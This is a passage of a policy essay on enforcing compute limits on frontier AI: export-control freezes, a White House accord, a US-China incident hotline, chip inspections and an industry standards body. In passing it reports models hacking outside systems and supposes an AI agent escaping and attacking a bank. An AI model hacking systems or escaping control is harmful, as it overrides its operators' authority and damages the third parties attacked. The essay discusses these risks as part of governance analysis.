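Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He says Anthropic moved the run from November to January mainly to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the models), not because anything had gone wrong.

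One commenter on that post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its chips to the next stage as usual. Another replied that a deception on this scale would probably prompt someone to blow the whistle. Published records of the company's compute before and during the delay would help settle the question.

Even if the delay is entirely genuine, Amodei's reply describes what it costs Anthropic, while his critics are asking how much it improves safety. Releasing a model six weeks late can lose a company a great deal of business, but if Lifland's estimate is roughly right, it gives the world only a few more days to prepare.

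The race with China leaves room for longer delays than these. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models and algorithms. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important advantage is compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI models do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more of them and recover lost ground faster. A cap on research compute would preserve that advantage, since the companies would keep their chips and could return them to research if China came too close.

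## Who would have the authority to inspect or punish?

A company will keep to a limit that hurts its business only if someone can detect violations and punish them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all accept that companies cannot do this alone. They said so at the G7 summit in June 2026, and Altman and Amodei repeated it at the United Nations in September. The American government has so far responded with a voluntary accord and an incident hotline with China, and apparently neither limits compute. When Washington stopped a frontier model in June, it used export-control law and did not restrict anyone's compute.

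### Why a private agreement would not hold

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a contract to keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP, and one of them secretly went over. The other two might never find out, because they have no right to enter a rival's data centre or question its staff. If they did find out, a court might refuse to enforce the contract, since US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output. The other two would probably respond by breaking the limit as well. Meta and xAI, which had never signed, would not be bound by the limit at all.

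A government can order a cloud company to reveal who rented its chips, question witnesses under oath, and fine a company that never agreed to the rule. Evaluators invited by a lab have none of these powers and could only report a breach, even if they saw it firsthand. Amodei's plan would give them offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman said OpenAI would admit them too.

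A promise to slow down also rules out very little until it includes a specific number. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out, and neither company had promised to hold off.

The European Commission has had the power to inspect and punish since August, but European law sets no limit on compute for it to enforce.

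### How Washington froze a model

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a review of frontier models before release. The review was voluntary, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* explains, whereas the Biden order that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier placed requirements on developers. But ten days later his administration barred Anthropic, on national security grounds, from letting foreign nationals use its newest models. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from the public altogether, presumably because it could not reliably tell a user's nationality from an account.

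This enforcement was fast and effective. The limit was clear, Anthropic's own customer records would show whether it was complying, and wilful violations of the main American export-control statute carry up to 20 years in prison. Enforcement didn't require counting chips, because Anthropic is an American company that had announced the models and could switch them off.

The same order would achieve much less against a Chinese developer, or one that had published its model for download, for the same reasons that Hassabis's ban from the US market would. Officials also cannot freeze a model they don't know about. The order covered finished models, so Anthropic could presumably go on training their successors. Chip records would help with undisclosed and unfinished models, but not with copies already in circulation.

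The freeze was also poor procedure, because Anthropic had to negotiate its models' release without knowing what the government required. A FLOP threshold has faults, but it would have let the company know before training began whether its models were covered.

Other governments noticed how easily they could lose access to American frontier models. Britain began to assess the economic and security damage this would cause, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). It is spending £1.1 billion on an AI hardware plan and £500 million on a domestic AI fund. If other allies do the same, more of the world's chips will be in countries where the United States cannot send inspectors without permission.

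### The coalition that the leaders took to the G7

Five days after the freeze, Amodei and Hassabis addressed heads of state at a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, with Altman also present. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the three called for a U.S.-led coalition to set rules for AI. Most of the details come from an unnamed source, who told CNBC that Amodei wanted to exclude China and have members cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components, and the dangers of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

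In remarks that OpenAI gave to reporters, Altman proposed something milder, a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of risks and give nations a place to cooperate. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take the lead on standards.

Chips came up at the lunch as goods for members to trade, as in Amodei's plan for a coalition that shares them. PYMNTS mentions no compute limit or inspections. It compares the idea to a NATO for AI. The comparison fits because a military alliance exists to protect its members from outsiders and has few ways to police the members themselves.

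The coalition would punish a country mainly by cutting off its access to chips and models. That would badly hurt Britain or Canada, and they had just seen from the June order that Washington could do it without consulting anybody.

### Leaving it to the companies

OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's July proposal and modeled on FINRA. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported no consensus on how to create it. The article mentions compute only as something Hassabis said the body would need for its own tests.

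Two weeks later the White House published a pact of its own. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred name for AI. Amodei signed it, along with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists four recommendations for developers:

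- internal controls that track a model's dangerous abilities and block it from launching cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an external auditor to verify that they work
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports

The company chooses the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The document refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

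Neither Basu nor Deutscher mentions a limit on compute, a register of chips or government inspections. That is a little surprising, since Nvidia signed the accord and could refuse to sell chips to a developer that had no external auditor. Such a condition of sale would have given the accord a real penalty.

On the day the accord was signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's auditor and board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously. But if the board had sided with the executives, nobody outside the company would have had the power to overrule them.

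### The Security Council and the hotline

Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei by video. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. He also argued that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but that the risks were "bigger than any one company". ABC News quotes neither of them on compute, chips or inspections.

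The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, which no other international body can do. However, the United States and China can each veto them, so the Council could punish a small country for breaking a compute limit but not the two countries that matter most. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and that America was far ahead of China and would stay there.

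His administration was more willing to deal with China directly. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks were part of wider consultations on trade, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, described them as candid and constructive (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

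Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the idea in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments. Each announces a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Neither quoted passage mentions chips, compute or inspections. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told the Associated Press that such working-level arrangements could make relations more stable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

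Bessent expected the November talks in Shenzhen to go a little further. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. This could help each country run better tests, but it would not let either see the other's results.

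A hotline is useful when both sides want to prevent a misunderstanding. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and attacked an American bank, for example, a quick call might persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered it. But each government decides what to report, and one that was secretly training a dangerous model would have no reason to call. The hotline could do more if the two countries also used it to give notice of large training runs, which the draft treaty suggests as an early step, though nobody has announced such a plan.

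### Denying chips or inspecting them

Amodei wants to keep chips from China and also to reach agreements with it. His September essay, as ABC News describes it, ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement requiring both countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent, and argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

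His comparison suits a limit on chips better than the speed limit he proposed. The first Soviet-American missile limits, in 1972, relied on satellites, because each side could count the other's silos from above. On-site inspections came 15 years later. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show whether an AI model inside one is improving its successor. A speed limit would therefore need inspectors, or some equally intrusive check, from the start.

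The best argument for denying chips is that the United States and a few allies control the supply, so they can start at once without anyone's permission and continue if talks fail. A larger stock of chips also lets a country catch up if a rival speeds ahead, as Parrack argues. Inspections don't offer that protection against a government that agrees to them and then hides a data centre. Export controls also provide leverage in negotiations, because China would give up more for chips it cannot buy than for chips it already has.

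The bargaining power from chip controls is only useful if the United States is prepared to relax them in return for inspections. Such a trade can work, as Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and closer monitoring by the IAEA in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. But the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. China would want some assurance that the United States would not do the same with chips. Amodei has not proposed this trade, since he wants to keep the controls while the two countries talk.

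The case for inspections starts with the concern that a lead of a few months over China may be too short to make very powerful AI safe. If China catches up later and nobody is monitoring its data centres, the danger is just as great. Denying China chips can make monitoring harder. A Chinese company that has smuggled chips has every reason to hide them, and if China makes its own, foreign governments will have no record of the supply.

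China's official statements leave some room for an agreement. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. But Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script, as Stan reported. Endorsing human control is much easier than accepting a foreign inspector in a Chinese data centre, and neither government accepted or rejected inspections in these statements.

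Inspections would need American consent as well as Chinese. China would hardly admit American inspectors without sending its own to data centres in Virginia and Texas, and a president who rejects global regulation seems unlikely to let them in. At present neither government has offered to admit inspectors, though much of the discussion treats Chinese secrecy as the main obstacle.

Bessent was probably right to leave export controls out of the talks for a hotline, since China could otherwise have asked for chips in return for every small step. But that approach will not work for inspections, because chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer. As a compromise, the United States could sell China a limited number of chips for use only in buildings that inspectors may enter. This would test whether inspections can work between rivals, but the United States would lose some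 of its lead, and inspectors would learn nothing about the chips China had smuggled or made for itself.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has a different objection to the labs' proposals. He accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of fear about AI to obtain strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow and its smaller competitors cannot. In August he wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Kahn, Sacks thinks models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers carried on without the same constraints. Sacks added that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize".

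Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and was also at the G7 lunch, agrees that AI needs guardrails but makes the same charge as people who want less regulation. In September, he accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post that The Straits Times quotes, he wrote that the dispute is over "who writes" the guardrails and whose interests they protect.

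Amodei replied on X to Sacks and his allies that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and pointed to the exemptions for developers that earn little revenue or spend little on training. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much compute, but he blamed the technology, not the rules. Altman's and Hassabis's proposals would also exempt start-ups, and Hassabis wants most board members of his proposed standards body to be independent.

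The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that the rules would crush start-ups. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict health rules, and that most people support licensing drivers. These examples count against Sacks's argument but don't answer Gomez's, because the city's largest restaurant chains don't run its health inspections.

Compute limits can favour the largest companies or restrain them, depending on the design. If a lab with a million H100s and a rival with 100,000 may each spend 15 per cent of their chips on making models more capable, they can use 150,000 and 15,000 for that work, so the tenfold gap remains. A rule that training runs may at most double in size each year would also preserve the gap if both labs grew as fast as it allowed. But a fixed ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would limit both labs to the same size of run, which the smaller one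 could complete in about a month. A standards body that consistently chose the first two designs would give Sacks and Gomez reason to be suspicious, although there are also honest arguments for a proportional cap.

### Could an industry body limit its funders' compute?

The labs might well pay for a body that restrains them. Each says it would like to slow down but fears the others wouldn't, and a limit on everyone would solve that problem. A lab that obeyed the limit would also want the body to catch any competitor that didn't, so on this view the labs funding the body would be its best informants.

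An AI oversight body would have difficulty punishing companies it relied on for funding. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually expel one without losing much of its budget. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared the costs of an AI body equally, any of them could take away a third of its budget by leaving. The companies would also have more reason to resist a limit on compute than a safety test, because a company that fails a test can fix the model and try again, while a cap on chips can restrict its growth for years. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors are paying for that growth.

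A compute cap would also raise an antitrust problem that shared tests mostly avoid. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is plausible for admitting evaluators or reporting incidents. But an agreement among the three largest labs to use fewer chips, however good their reasons, looks much more like the cartel Gomez described, and they would be unwise to try it without explicit government permission.

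American stockbroking offers a way to divide the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, sets the minimum amount of liquid capital each firm must hold. FINRA, which the industry funds, checks the firms' accounts. A firm that falls below the minimum must normally stop doing business until it has made up the shortfall.

An AI standards body could enforce a compute limit in the same way. It could employ people who understand the labs' chip logs, and a federal agency could set the limit, hear appeals and punish violations. Congress would first have to give an agency those powers. Until then, a lab that objected to the body's limit could leave.
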